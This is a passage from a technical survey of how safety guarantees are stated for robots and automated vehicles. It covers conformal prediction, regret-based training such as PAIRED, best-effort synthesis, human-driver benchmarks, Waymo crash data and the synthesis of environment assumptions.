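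Even this result required the program to accept plans that slightly broke the constraints, because about 5% of the times the robot replanned, no plan satisfied them all. In a longer, 90-second run among three obstacles, the circles reduced collisions from three to one. Vu and Nguyen point out that the guarantee holds at each step but does not cover a whole run.

Guo and colleagues' comparison showed the difficulty with planners that treat such regions as off limits, and *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) reports the same difficulty. A higher coverage rate can leave the robot with no feasible plan. The robot then keeps following its previous plan, and the guarantee no longer applies once it continues past the period the predictions covered.

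The title refers to another problem, that people react to robots. If a company collects errors near a slow robot and then deploys a faster one, pedestrians may move differently, and the old errors would then no longer be exchangeable with the new ones. The paper addresses this by simulating how people would respond to the robot's plan. However, it used the same ORCA model for both the simulated people and the people in its tests, and it acknowledges that real crowds may be harder to match.

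### Collisions and completed tasks at different safety levels

All three methods have a setting for caution, so experimenters can measure the tradeoff between safety and performance. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) measured it with a simulated underwater robot. The robot maintains a set of estimates of where things are, and a safety condition limits its movements. The table shows the outcomes of 100 simulations for each of three versions of the condition.

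| Where the safety condition must hold | Reached the target | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average over all the guesses | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| In all but the worst 10% of guesses | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| On average over the worst 10% of guesses | 91 | 0 | 9 |

Moving from the first setting to the second prevented most collisions and doubled the number of successes. With the third setting, nine robots neither collided nor arrived within 10 seconds, and according to the paper they may have been stuck. A hundred runs are too few to show that the third setting is safer than the second, because a difference of three collisions could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the nine timeouts.

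A margin that is too wide can be worse than none. *PA-SaR* (2026) simulated search-and-rescue robots that could be knocked off course, testing each planner on the same 500 missions. Without a margin, the robots finished 97.2% of missions, but only 50.2% without a collision. With a fixed margin, the share finished without a collision fell to 34.4%, mostly because the robots left missions unfinished. With a margin that adapted to conditions, that share was 81.2%.

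Neither margin prevented collisions with fire. The paper suggests a possible but unverified reason. When a robot's position starts to burn, the planner may reject a safe escape because something could push the robot back into the fire, so the robot stays where it is.

Results of this kind can mislead if they leave out the tasks for which a robot finds no plan. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), raising the promised level from 30% to 90% raised the share of plans that completed the task from about 80% to 100%. But the planner found a plan less often as the level rose, though it still found one in most cases. A buyer needs to know both how often the planner finds a plan and how often those plans work. Similarly, in one scene of *IndustryNav* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that steer robots through industrial sites, a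 model had a collision rate of only 1.77% but completed none of its tasks.

### Operating domains with frequencies

To use any of these claims for a whole vehicle, its maker has to say how often each condition in the operational design domain occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains why with a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test set of 900 dogs and 100 cats. Both figures are correct, but neither test set has the mix of animals that the customer cares about. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

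Wiesbrock proposes describing the domain as a structured list of everything that can occur in it, with a probability for each combination. His main example is a driverless train, whose list includes types of track, signals and weather. There are too many combinations to enter by hand, so the modeller gives the frequency of each feature and describes how features depend on each other, and algorithms calculate the probabilities of the combinations. An analysis that treated lightning and storms as independent, for example, would underestimate the risk, because they often occur together and then do more damage than either does alone.

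Ideally, the modeller should divide the list finely enough that the system is equally likely to fail in any two cases within the same category. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly achievable in practice, but argues that a rough statistical model is still better than none.

He also points out that any average can hide a high failure rate in one group. Suppose a train is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. Its system misses people with light skin in one case in 10 billion and people with dark skin in two cases in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as the rule allows. He proposes applying the limit to each group separately. In the terms used above, this adds one distribution per group to the class $\mathcal{D}$.

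*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) does a small version of this for a warehouse vehicle. It defines 16 situations by four yes-or-no questions: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, whether an obstacle is nearby, whether a human is nearby, and whether another robot is nearby. Tests supply the probability of moving from each situation to another or to a failure. With nothing nearby, for example, the vehicle has an 85% chance of staying in that situation at the next step, a 3% chance of meeting a human and a 1% chance of failing. A program then computes the chance of failure in fewer than ten steps from each starting situation.

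The failure rates range from 11% to 44%. The most dangerous starting point has only another robot nearby, while the safest has an obstacle, a human and another robot. This order is so odd, and the rates so high, that the numbers are best read as an illustration of the method. The method does show which situations to fix first, and it can identify quiet situations that put a vehicle at risk because they often lead to dangerous ones.

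This approach is weak in situations that the tests never reached. In one example, Proma and colleagues assume that testers never saw the four situations with both a door and an obstacle, and remove those situations from the model. A box left in a doorway then has a probability of zero. They acknowledge that this can leave out rare but critical situations.

### Rare events and changing conditions

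For rare events, the amount of testing needed soon becomes impractical. If a car has p fatal crashes per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is about $e^{-pn}$. To be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than p, its maker needs

$$e^{-pn}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher (the 440 million km that Pek and colleagues cite). After one death, the car needs about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion, and showing that it is 20% safer than human drivers takes billions of miles. Driverless fleets have since driven far enough to be compared with human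 drivers on more common kinds of crash, but the calculation for deaths is unchanged.

The other methods have the same limit. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of test cases needed when the true failure rate is about half the permitted one. If a train may miss one person in a million and the tester accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction, the formula gives about 32 million cases, each with a person on the track. Conformal prediction with α at one in a million needs at least 999,999 past errors, because no finite circle is large enough with fewer. Simulation can supply this much data, but the result depends on how well the simulation matches the world. Worst-case guarantees based on physical limits avoid this problem.

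Distributions also change after the data are collected. The underwater robot with the middle setting collided in 3 of 100 simulations under the conditions it was designed for, and in 11 of 100 when the distribution shifted. Vu and Nguyen found that planners with and without conformal circles both failed when obstacles turned more sharply than any in the recorded data. They suggest recalibrating when behaviour changes, or using adaptive versions that adjust the radius as errors occur. An adaptive version can correct its long-run error rate, but only after some of its predictions have failed.

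A modest rise in the chance of delay can make a rare failure much more common. If roadworks raise the delivery robot's chance of delay on each segment from 20% to 30%, the share of late deliveries rises from 0.09% to about 1.1%. Even at the new rate, only one delivery in 94 is late, so the company could take weeks to notice the problem from late deliveries. It would notice much sooner by counting delays. Thirty trips cross 300 segments, on which the company would expect about 60 delays and would now see about 90.

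## Claims relative to the best that could be done

Makers often don't know how frequently each environment will occur, so they can't always state a failure rate. A fourth kind of claim doesn't require these frequencies. The maker keeps a wide environment set E, but compares the system's performance in each environment with the best that anyone could have achieved there. If a landslide has closed every road to the station, a car that fails to get there has done as well as it could.

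### Regret and the parked car

Regret is the gap between what a system achieves in an environment and the best achievable there. If U(S, e) is the payoff of system S in environment e, then

$$\text{regret}(S,e)=\max_{S'}U(S',e)-U(S,e),$$

where S′ ranges over all the strategies available. A relative guarantee puts a limit on this regret in every environment in E.

In this constructed example, a car has three strategies and may meet three environments. The first three columns of numbers are payoffs.

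| Strategy | Clear road | Pedestrian steps out | Road blocked | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Drive carefully | 8 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Drive fast | 10 | −100 | −1 | −100 | 106 |

A designer who chooses the policy with the best worst case has to leave the car parked. On the blocked road, a careful car loses 1 for a wasted trip, while a parked car loses nothing. The car therefore stays parked in every environment because of the one where nothing useful can be done.

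The best achievable payoffs are 10 on the clear road, 6 with the pedestrian and 0 on the blocked road. The parked car falls 10 short of the best payoff on the clear road, and the fast car falls 106 short when it hits the pedestrian. The careful car never falls more than 2 short. This shortfall is called regret, and a designer who follows the minimax regret rule chooses careful driving because its worst regret is the smallest.

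Environments that cause the same damage whatever the car does have no effect on regret. If an earthquake gives every strategy a payoff of −1,000, every worst payoff falls to −1,000, but the regrets do not change. The designer can leave earthquakes in E without having to design for them.

Regret also depends on options that nobody should choose. Suppose the car could take a cross-country route with a payoff of 12 when the road is blocked and −10 otherwise. The best achievable payoff on the blocked road rises from 0 to 12, so the largest regrets become 12 for parking, 13 for careful driving and 20 for the new route. Parking is now the minimax-regret choice, although the payoffs of parking and careful driving haven't changed. Anyone making a claim about regret therefore has to state which strategies the system is compared with.

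### Training against an opponent who must leave a way through

The same difference appears when one program designs environments to train another. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained simulated agents to find a goal in mazes by trial and error, while a second program placed the walls. If the second program earns points whenever the agent fails, it soon learns to wall off the goal. No agent can solve such a maze, so the agent learns nothing from it.

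Paying the maze-builder for the agent's regret removes this incentive, but nobody knows the best achievable score in a newly built maze. The paper's method, PAIRED, estimates it with a rival agent that learns alongside the first:

1. The maze-builder sets out a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The program takes the rival's best score, subtracts the first agent's average score, and uses the difference as the estimated regret.
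4. The maze-builder and the rival learn to raise this number, and the first agent learns to lower it.

In an impossible maze both agents score zero, so the maze-builder earns nothing. Because a quick solution scores higher than a slow one, the maze-builder earns most from the easiest maze that the rival can solve and the first agent can't. As the first agent improves, the mazes have to get harder.

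Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents in human-designed mazes that no agent had seen. For each training method, they ran 50 attempts at each maze.

| Training mazes | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Built to maximise regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |
| Built to make the agent fail | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED did much better than the other two methods on these hard mazes but still failed most of the time. On easy test mazes, all three methods did well.

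In another experiment, a simulated one-legged robot was trained to hop while an opponent pushed on its joints. Once the opponent could push as hard as the robot, one rewarded for making the robot fail drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. An opponent rewarded for the robot's regret kept the task possible, and the robot trained against it later coped better with changes in mass and friction.

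The paper traces the two rules to the statisticians Abraham Wald, who proposed choosing the best worst case, and Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret. It gives an example similar to the parked car, with two strategies and two environments. One strategy scores 0 in both environments, and a second scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Wald's rule picks the first.

Minimising the maximum regret also differs from maximising the average. In another of their examples, one strategy scores 75 in each of five environments. Five others each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one. If the environments are equally likely, each of these five averages 80, so a designer who maximises the average accepts a score of 0 in one environment. A designer who minimises the maximum regret chooses the strategy that always scores 75, because it is never more than 25 below the best score available.

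Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret picks a strategy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, under two conditions. First, a single strategy that does this must exist. Second, every outcome must be clearly a success or a failure, meaning that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of payoffs within either class.

### When every choice leaves high regret

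Such cases arise when two environments look the same but require opposite actions. Suppose an ambulance robot comes to a bridge that may or may not bear its weight. If the bridge is sound, the robot must cross or the patient will die. If the bridge is weak, crossing will destroy the robot and kill the patient, but a second ambulance will arrive in time if the robot waits. If each disaster counts as a loss of 100, a robot that always crosses has a regret of 100 at the weak bridge, and one that always waits has a regret of 100 at the sound bridge. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 50 in both environments, and no strategy can guarantee less.

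The best available guarantee is then "regret at most 50", which is nearly worthless to the patient. But the designer can infer from it that better planning won't help and that the robot needs more information. If the robot could test the bridge for a penalty of 5, its largest regret would fall to 5.

Unavoidable regret also interferes with training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) combines ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones where the agent can't see whether the goal is to the left or the right. The reward in a T-maze is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. An agent that guesses at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 however long it trains. In an ordinary maze the reward is at most 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9. An algorithm that chooses mazes to maximize regret therefore ends up presenting only T-mazes, and the agent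 stops learning to solve ordinary ones.

A game with 64 levers, one of them correct, shows how much an agent can lose by training on the highest-regret games. Sometimes the agent can see which lever is correct, and sometimes it has to guess for stakes ten times as high. An agent trained this way practised almost nothing but guessing. It guessed right about one time in 64, which is the best anyone can do, but it also failed when it could see the correct lever.

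Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to minimise regret in stages. The first stage is ordinary minimax regret. The program then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments where regret is largest, sets those environments aside, and minimises the largest regret in the rest, repeating the process with whatever environments remain. The original limit on regret still holds, and the limit for the remaining environments can only improve or stay the same. In the lever game, the agent trained this way always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer. In a simulated walking task, a four-legged robot trained this way scored 257, compared with −50 for ordinary regret-based training.

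Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to contain unavoidable regret, and they acknowledge that it had not been a major problem in many earlier tests. It still matters for guarantees, because two systems can have the same largest regret and perform very differently everywhere else. A buyer who learns only that a delivery robot's regret never exceeds 50 can't tell whether the robot guesses at every junction or only at the unreadable ones. The maker could give separate limits on regret for environments that the robot can tell apart.

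### Estimating the best achievable result

All these methods depend on what the best strategy would have achieved, which nobody knows in realistic settings. PAIRED uses its rival agent as a stand-in for the best strategy, so if a maze has a solution that neither agent has found, the estimated regret is zero and the weakness stays hidden. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this approximation, and notes that the direct alternative, training a separate best strategy for each environment, requires a lot of training when learning takes many attempts. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) picks environments by p(1 − p) instead of regret, where p is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

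Two cheaper estimates are common. One scores mazes highly when the agent does better than it expected to, which is hard to square with the idea of regret. The other takes the agent's best score so far as the best achievable, so it shows little regret in a hard maze that the agent has never solved. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a third. Let V(s) be the score the agent can expect from position s onwards, and let $r_k$ be the reward it collects at step k. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards,

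$$\text{regret}\ \ge\ \max_t\Big[\sum_{k<t}r_k+V(s_t)\Big]-V(s_0).$$

Suppose the agent expects 0.5 at the start, reaches a fork from which it can expect 0.8, and then takes a wrong turn. If the maze is deterministic, a better agent could reach the same fork and get 0.8 from there, so the regret is at least 0.3.

In practice the program has to learn V, and if it overestimates V, an unsolvable maze can look like one with high regret. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to every maze that the agent has never solved. This also discards solvable mazes that are still too hard for the agent. They report that their estimate trained better agents than older estimates did, so discarding those mazes may be acceptable for training.

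A guarantee has to put an upper limit on a system's regret. Comparing the system with a rival gives only a lower limit, and even that can be wrong if the rival was lucky. To get an upper limit, the maker needs to know a limit on how well any strategy could do. This limit sometimes comes from physics or law. A car that obeys a 50 km/h limit can't cover 10 km in less than 12 minutes, so a car that takes 15 minutes has a regret of at most 3 minutes, even if nobody knows the best route through the traffic.

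### Rare situations and the wrong goal

Regret can reveal a fault that average performance hides. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. In this kind of failure, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

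Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best average may well leave this behaviour unchanged. But the mouse's regret in the unusual mazes can be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that nearly maximising the average allows the wrong goal if the mazes that reveal it are rare enough. They also prove that a strategy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum comes within ε of the best average under every possible distribution of mazes.

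The second result assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in, so that it can achieve zero regret in every maze. When the agent can't see this, as in the T-mazes, the unavoidable regret weakens the bound. The result also assumes that the designers can build the revealing mazes and that the reward is correct in them. If the designers had also forgotten to reward cheese outside the corner, regret would not expose the mistake. In the experiments, agents trained with regret-based methods pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on random mazes, but the training did not always find a minimax-regret strategy.

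### Strategies that nothing else beats

A version of this idea for logical specifications needs no payoffs. In *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, Damm and Finkbeiner (2011) consider a driver-assistance system that should above all keep the car safe and, if possible, avoid braking. They compare three strategies: never brake, brake whenever an obstacle warning appears, and brake all the time. None of them can guarantee safety, because a tyre may fail just after an obstacle appears. Requiring a strategy to succeed in every environment therefore doesn't distinguish between the three.

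One strategy dominates another, without "remorse", if for every sequence of disturbances it does at least as well as the other would under the same sequence. Constant braking does worse than braking on a warning, because it brakes even when there is no danger.

Whether braking on a warning is better than never braking depends on how detailed the model is. A simple model leaves out lanes, so a car that ignores a warning may or may not hit the obstacle, and the driver could regret either choice in hindsight. In a model that includes lanes, a warning means that the obstacle is in the car's own lane, so braking is always the better response. The added detail lets the designer identify a best strategy, but it doesn't make the car any safer if a tyre bursts.

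In many tasks no strategy dominates all the others. A weaker requirement is that a strategy be best-effort, which means that no other strategy succeeds in every environment where it does and in at least one more. If success in the payoff table means arriving without hitting anyone, the careful car succeeds on the clear road and with the pedestrian, the fast car succeeds only on the clear road, and the parked car never succeeds. Careful driving is therefore the only best-effort strategy of the three. The blocked road doesn't affect this result because none of the three succeeds there.

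De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, summarise the advantages of best-effort strategies. A best-effort strategy always exists, even when no strategy wins in every environment. If a winning strategy does exist, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. Computing a best-effort strategy is in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis, whose worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. In their tests, the fastest of three implementations outperformed leading tools that look only for winning strategies.

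The method sorts the situations the robot may reach into three kinds: those from which the robot can force success, those from which it can succeed only if the environment cooperates, and those from which it can't succeed at all. A best-effort strategy forces success wherever it can. Where success depends on the environment, the strategy keeps success possible for as long as it can, and if the robot reaches a situation from which it can force success, the strategy does so.

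Requiring a best-effort strategy rules out careless failure but allows some foolish choices. Suppose a delivery robot must commit to one of two corridors without seeing which is open. The left corridor is open one day a year, and the right corridor is open on all the others. Both choices are best-effort, because each succeeds on a day when the other fails. Comparing their largest regrets doesn't favor either choice, because the two are equal. A reason to prefer the right corridor has to take into account how often each one is open.

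Best effort also helps decide who is to blame. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robot that looks after a plant and doesn't know whether it will rain. If the robot never waters the plant and no rain falls, the plant dies. The robot is responsible without excuse if another strategy would have saved the plant and was at least as good in any weather. The paper shows that this is equivalent to the robot's strategy not being best-effort, so a robot that fails despite following a best-effort strategy has an excuse.

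### Guaranteeing some goals and trying for the rest

Most users have several goals and want some more than others. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) arranges goals in tiers, each more demanding than the one below. Its example is a cleaning robot in a circular building with four offices and two labs. The robot should clean Office D. It would be better if it also cleaned Lab II, and better still if it cleaned the lab first. The building manager may lock the gates to the labs at any time.

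A best-effort strategy for the first goal alone might clean Office D and stop there. One for the second goal alone might start with the lab and get locked in, leaving Office D dirty. The paper's strategy goes to Office D through the other offices, cleans it, and then cleans the lab if the gate is still open. At every moment it secures as many tiers as it can and, without putting those at risk, preserves the chance of achieving more. Such a strategy always exists, and the extra computation needed to find it grows only with the square of the number of tiers.

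Tiers help only if the first one is something a moving system can guarantee, such as avoiding crashes under stated assumptions. If the first tier is "cause no crash in any possible environment" and the second is "reach the station", the strategy must protect the first before trying for the second, so on a public road the car will nearly always stay parked.

### A careful human driver as the benchmark

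Since regulators can't compute the best possible driving, they compare automated cars with a good human driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, refers to a "competent and careful human driver". Its guidance includes a simple model of how such a driver responds when another vehicle cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the modelled driver would have crashed too, the guidance treats the crash as unpreventable.

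Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another vehicle cuts in at a steady 40 km/h. The modelled driver would close 6.4 m of the gap before braking and another 3.6 m while slowing, and so needs a gap of 10 m when the danger first appears. A computer that started braking after 0.2 seconds would need only 4.7 m. If the gap is 7 m, a crash would be excused under the human benchmark, even though the computer could have avoided it. A car can therefore meet the human benchmark and still have high regret compared with the best its sensors and brakes allow.

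A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems in general uses the same standard. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations was due to vote on it that June. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles.

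The best-known evidence compares crash rates. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted the crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis up to January 2025. The crash data came from reports required by US law, and the mileage came from Waymo. For the human benchmark, they used crash data matched by city, road type and vehicle type.

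Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with reported injuries, crashes with airbag deployment, and crashes with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes with injuries were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

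This is strong evidence that the cars crash less than people do in those places, but several limits matter for the legal standard. The benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If careful drivers had 40% of the average crash rate, a fleet that halved the average rate would still crash more often than they do. A 96% reduction leaves a much larger margin, but the study doesn't measure careful drivers separately. Waymo employees wrote the study, although they used public crash reports. The cars also haven't driven nearly far enough to compare death rates. Crash rates also leave out other failures, such as a taxi blocking a fire engine.

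Waymo has also compared its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. The company reported in 2022 that, in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, its software avoided 75% of the collisions and the model avoided 62.5%. This is closer to measuring regret, because both drivers face the same environments. But the comparison depends on the company's own model of human attention and on a small number of reconstructed crashes.

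### Low regret and great harm

Regret measures avoidable loss, so a system can have low regret even when people die. If the best strategy in some environment kills two people, a car that kills two people there has zero regret. Weast's boxed-in car also has zero regret when a neighbouring car rams it. Regret is a reasonable way to judge the car's driving, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the trip is for a passenger.

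The result also depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose a car passes a row of parked cars at 50 km/h and a child runs out 10 m ahead. With half a second to react and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 19 m to stop, so it hits the child at about 43 km/h. If the comparison starts when the child appears, the regret is zero, because braking could not have done better. If it starts at the beginning of the street, the regret is all of the child's injuries, because at 30 km/h the car would have stopped in 8.5 m.

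The maker could also lower the regret by comparing the car only with strategies that use its own worn brakes. Starting the comparison before the trip and including better brakes among the options closes both gaps, but makes the best achievable result even harder to work out. Low regret would still not rule out serious harm in environments where even the best strategy causes it. To protect people there, a regulator has to set a separate limit on harm or keep the cars out of those environments.

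## Working out where a system keeps its guarantee

All the claims so far begin with the environment. A designer fixes the set E, perhaps with a distribution over it, and then looks for a system that does well enough there. The fifth kind of claim reverses the order. An engineer takes a system S and a property P, and works out the environments in which S has P:

$$E(S,P)=\{\,e : S \text{ has } P \text{ in } e\,\}.$$

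Take the earlier car that passes a pedestrian, with reaction time r = 0.5 s, braking b = 8 m/s² and length L = 4.5 m. Instead of assuming a top speed for the pedestrian, suppose that the car always drives at v = 10 m/s (36 km/h). The same condition, solved for the time T that the pedestrian needs to reach the car's path, becomes

$$T\ \ge\ r+\frac{v}{2b}+\frac{L}{v}\ \approx\ 1.58\text{ s}.$$

The guarantee therefore covers a pedestrian three metres away who runs at up to 1.9 m/s, or one six metres away at up to 3.8 m/s. For a second car that can brake at 10 m/s², the threshold drops to 1.45 s. This car is safe with every pedestrian that the first is safe with, and with some others. The comparison needs no assumption about how fast people run.

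A parked car has a larger computed set than either, because it never causes a crash by driving, no matter what the pedestrian does. A large computed set is therefore useful only if the system also does its task.

### The weakest assumption that makes a task possible

An engineer can start on this before any system exists. Given a specification φ that no system can meet, the aim is to find an assumption ψ that makes ψ ⇒ φ realizable and excludes as few environments as possible. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example that they simplified from a troublesome hardware specification. At each step the environment may send a request, a cancel signal, both or neither, and the system decides whether to issue a grant. There are two rules:

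1. Every request must be followed by a grant, at the next step or later.
2. If a step has a cancel signal or a grant, the next step must have no grant.

No system can keep both rules. If the environment sends a request and cancels at every step, the second rule forbids every grant and the request is never answered. The table shows what happens when the designer adds assumptions.

| Assumption about the environment | Is it enough? |
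|---|---|
| It never cancels | Yes, but the system can then ignore the cancel signal altogether |
| It keeps returning to steps without a cancel | Yes, but it must do so even when nobody has made a request |
| For every request, there is a step without a cancel, either the same step or a later one | No |
| After every request, there is a later step without a cancel | Yes |
| After every request, there is a later step with either no cancel or a grant | Yes, and it asks less than the row above |

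"Never cancel" demands too much because the guarantee lapses the first time anybody cancels, even if the system could easily have coped.

The third assumption is too weak because the system has to choose its output at each step before it sees that step's input. Suppose a request arrives at step 0 without a cancel. If the system grants at step 1, the environment makes a second request in that step, also without a cancel, and cancels at every step afterwards. The grant comes too early to answer the second request, and the second rule forbids any later grant. If the system doesn't grant at step 1, the environment cancels from then on and the first request goes unanswered. Both cases satisfy the assumption, because each request arrives in a step without a cancel.

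The problem goes away if the step without a cancel must come after the request. The system can then grant one step after the cancel-free step, unless it is already granting, in which case the request has been answered.

Even the assumption in the last row is not the weakest possible. Chatterjee and colleagues give a weaker one, which places no restrictions on the environment once the system has broken its own rules. Some tasks have no single weakest assumption. Suppose a taxi must choose one of two station exits and stay there until a passenger arrives. Either of two assumptions is enough: that somebody will come to the north exit, or that somebody will come to the south exit. Assuming only that somebody will come to one or the other is not enough, because the taxi might wait at the wrong exit.

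Chatterjee and colleagues compute an assumption about the environment in two steps, using the game between system and environment. They first forbid every environment move after which the two sides could no longer meet the specification together. There is exactly one smallest set of such moves, and a program can find it in polynomial time. They then require some of the remaining moves to be fair, which means that if the environment keeps getting the chance to make such a move, it must keep making it. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program instead finds a set that would no longer be sufficient if any move were removed. They also require that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does, so the system can't win by forcing the environment to violate it.

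For the request example, this produced an assumption good enough to build a working system. But they could not find a formula for it in their temporal logic and had to present it as a diagram of an automaton.

### Assumptions from the environment's winning strategy

A designer can't judge whether an assumption is reasonable without understanding it. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore look only for assumptions of a few simple forms. When no system can meet a specification, a synthesis program can output a counter-strategy, which the environment can follow to make any system violate the specification. Their method looks for statements that are true of every run of the counter-strategy, such as "from some point on, the environment cancels at every step". The negation of any such statement is a candidate assumption,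 because an environment that obeys it can't follow that counter-strategy. If no system can meet the specification even with the candidate added, the program computes a new counter-strategy and repeats the search.

In one test, the system is a lift with three floors that may move up only if somebody has pressed a button. The designer then requires the lift to keep visiting every floor. The environment can prevent this by never pressing a button. From this one strategy, the program generated three candidate assumptions about the environment, one of which contradicted the specification. The other two were that somebody keeps pressing a button from time to time, and that every step in which nobody presses a button is followed by one in which somebody does. Alur and colleagues prefer the first of these two.

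Alur and colleagues also took a working specification for a bus, the shared channel through which parts of a chip communicate, and deleted the assumption that the bus keeps becoming ready. Their program recovered the assumption after analysing one counter-strategy with five states and generating five candidates. It also found that the specification would be realizable if one device never requested the bus after the first step. That is as poor a repair as "never cancel", and they leave it to the user to reject it.

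This kind of search adds assumptions one at a time, so an early one may become unnecessary. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, record which counter-strategies each assumption rules out, and delete an assumption when the others rule out all of them too. They compared this with the older search on three versions of the bus and three robots, running each for 24 hours. They also tried a hybrid that keeps both the shortened and the full sets of assumptions. The table gives the number of solutions found, with the most common number of assumptions per solution in brackets.

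| Specification | Older search | With deletion | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, 2 devices | 84 (4) | 59 (2) | 229 (2) |
| Bus, 4 devices | 48 (4) | 24 (3) | 93 (4) |
| Bus, 8 devices | 10 (4) | 0 | 3 (4) |
| Lego-sorting robot | 28 (5) | 22 (1) | 59 (6) |
| Self-balancing robot | 896 (3) | 483 (2) | 680 (2) |
| Humanoid robot | 150 (3) | 36 (1) | 164 (2) |

Deletion gave shorter solutions but fewer of them, and none for the largest bus. One of the hybrid's three solutions for that bus made all ten of the older ones redundant. The counts include some logically equivalent solutions, because Cavezza and colleagues did not check for equivalence. A designer of the self-balancing robot would still have hundreds of assumptions to choose from, any of which would make the task possible. The search can't help with that choice because it uses only the specification, so somebody still has to find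 out whether one of the assumptions is true.

### Safe envelopes

Once a system is finished, an engineer can compute how far its environment may depart from what the designers expected before the system loses its guarantee. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) models the expected environment $e_0$ as a diagram of states connected by transitions. Each transition is a triple (q, a, q′), meaning action a can take the environment from state q to state q′. A deviation d is a set of extra transitions, and $e_0+d$ is the environment with those transitions added. The system tolerates d if it still has property P in $e_0+d$.

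They consider only safety properties, so they don't need to study missing transitions. Removing something that could happen can't make a safe system unsafe.

Two extra transitions may each be harmless alone but cause harm together, so there may be no single largest tolerated deviation. The safe envelope Δ is therefore a list of all the maximal ones:

$$\Delta=\{\,d : S \text{ has } P \text{ in } e_0+d,\ \text{and no larger feasible deviation containing } d \text{ is tolerated}\,\}.$$

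Each d in the list must also be feasible, meaning that it satisfies any constraints the engineer has set on what could really happen. The system tolerates a feasible deviation exactly when some member of Δ contains it.

The obvious way to compute Δ is to test every set of extra transitions. With five environment states and nine actions, there are 5 × 9 × 5 = 225 possible transitions. If the expected environment already contains ten of these, the other 215 give 2²¹⁵ sets to test, or about 5 × 10⁶⁴.

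Meira-Góes and colleagues use a game instead:

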